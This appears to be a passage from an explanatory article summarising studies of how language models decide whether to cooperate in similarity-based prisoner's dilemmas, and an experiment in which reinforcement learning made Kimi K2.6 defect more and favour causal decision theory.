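A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models recognise this by attributing the score to one of ten sources. Seven were existing benchmarks, including tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge. An eighth, a set of questions about similarity-based prisoner's dilemmas, should be highly relevant. The other two compared random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses and should be irrelevant.

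The source of the similarity score had surprisingly little effect. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma seemed to treat those scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An EDT agent would ignore a score it knew was random, so in these cases the models were reacting to the word "similar" more than to any evidence.

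The researchers then used real scores, calculated from how often each pair of models agreed on questions from four benchmarks, and told each pair its score before a game. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that the models almost always defected, with an average payoff of 1.02. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, which is 73% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

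When a model read another's answers and reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam and rated their similarity itself, the ratings were far higher than the actual rate of agreement, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Reading the reasoning mattered most, because ratings based on the answers alone were lower. The higher payoffs show that overestimating similarity can help a group if every member does it, but a model that overestimates its similarity to one that always defects will get nothing.

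### Inferring similarity from past play

Outside an experiment, a model would usually have to judge similarity from what the other agent has done. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. In simple social dilemmas, optimally planning agents consistently settled into stable cooperation, whereas classical game theory predicts mutual defection. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents had no similarity score and had to infer similarity from earlier play.

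Meulemans and colleagues explain this with the embedded agent from their 2025 theory, which cooperates once it is confident enough, based on past play, that the other player is like itself. If they are right, the models must start with a fairly high prior probability of facing a similar player, because embedded agents with a low prior never start cooperating.

Cooperation alone can't confirm this explanation, because a CDT agent would also cooperate if it believed that the other player repeats its moves. The results on stated similarity provide some independent support, because many models in those experiments reasoned explicitly from the other player's similarity to themselves. Kundu and colleagues also mention a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether it was the same model.

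Similarity between models is also associated with cooperation when the models aren't told they are similar. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Potter, Eisape and colleagues had 276 pairs of models play eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel and creative results. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as differences in performance. But models with similar habits may simply find it easier to coordinate, so the link doesn't show that they were reasoning about their similarity.

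### How training can reward defection

Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) might push models towards CDT, because many of its algorithms favour actions that cause a higher reward. To test this, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. In one version, two instances of the same model, given the same instructions, played vendors choosing whether to hold or slash their prices.

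At the start of training, Kimi's reasoning on this problem resembled the philosophical debate. It began with the argument that slashing earns more whatever the other vendor does, moved to the argument that the other vendor would probably reason the same way, and ended with the choice to hold.

The training repeated the following steps:

1. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer received a grade equal to the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 answers.
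3. Answers with grades above the group's average became more likely, and those below it became less likely.

The table shows the grades for three possible groups.

| Cooperating answers out of 16 | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Against any fixed mix of opponents, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. The gap in the table is 17/15 because no answer plays against itself, so a defector faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does. Training therefore makes defection more likely in every mixed group, even though more defection lowers the group's average. A model that always cooperated would earn 1 point per game, and one that always defected would earn 0.

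Bell and colleagues had already found the same problem in simpler learners. The update credits each answer with the difference it makes when the others are held fixed, but changing the model changes all 16 answers. The result depends on how the researchers paired the answers. If each answer had played against an exact copy of itself, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and the same algorithm would have rewarded cooperation.

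### From defecting to endorsing CDT

As expected, Kimi learned to defect in the games it was trained on. More interestingly, its stated views also changed. After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory, in a test with 1,000 samples. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and only 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

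The change depended heavily on the wording of the question:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Favours CDT after being told that LessWrong users typically endorse one-boxing | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Says that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Says that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

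The last two answers are hard to reconcile, since most LessWrong users recommend cooperating. When the question mentioned LessWrong, Kimi tended to conclude eventually in its reasoning that cooperation is rational. The training seems to have made Kimi more likely to raise arguments for CDT, without giving it a consistent belief that CDT is correct.

In an earlier training run, Kimi dismissed LessWrong users as amateurs while choosing CDT, which raised the possibility that training had made it hostile to the site. Further tests did not support this. Before training, just over half of the answers that chose CDT on that question already included a hostile remark about LessWrong. After training, Kimi called the site's users overconfident 58 times out of 100, down from 80.

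The researchers stress that they showed only that such an effect is possible. They deliberately chose a simple environment where producing it would take few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a released model on games that so directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar incentives may arise when developers train many agents together on more ordinary tasks. The pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and less consistent there, but the total amount of training could be far larger. Developers may be able to reverse the effect easily by training for the attitudes they want.

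Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in practice. Leading models have already been through a lot of reinforcement learning and still lean towards EDT or FDT, so any pressure towards CDT has been weak, or something else has outweighed it. The researchers suggest a contest in which one team would look for realistic training that makes models favour CDT and another would try to prevent the change.
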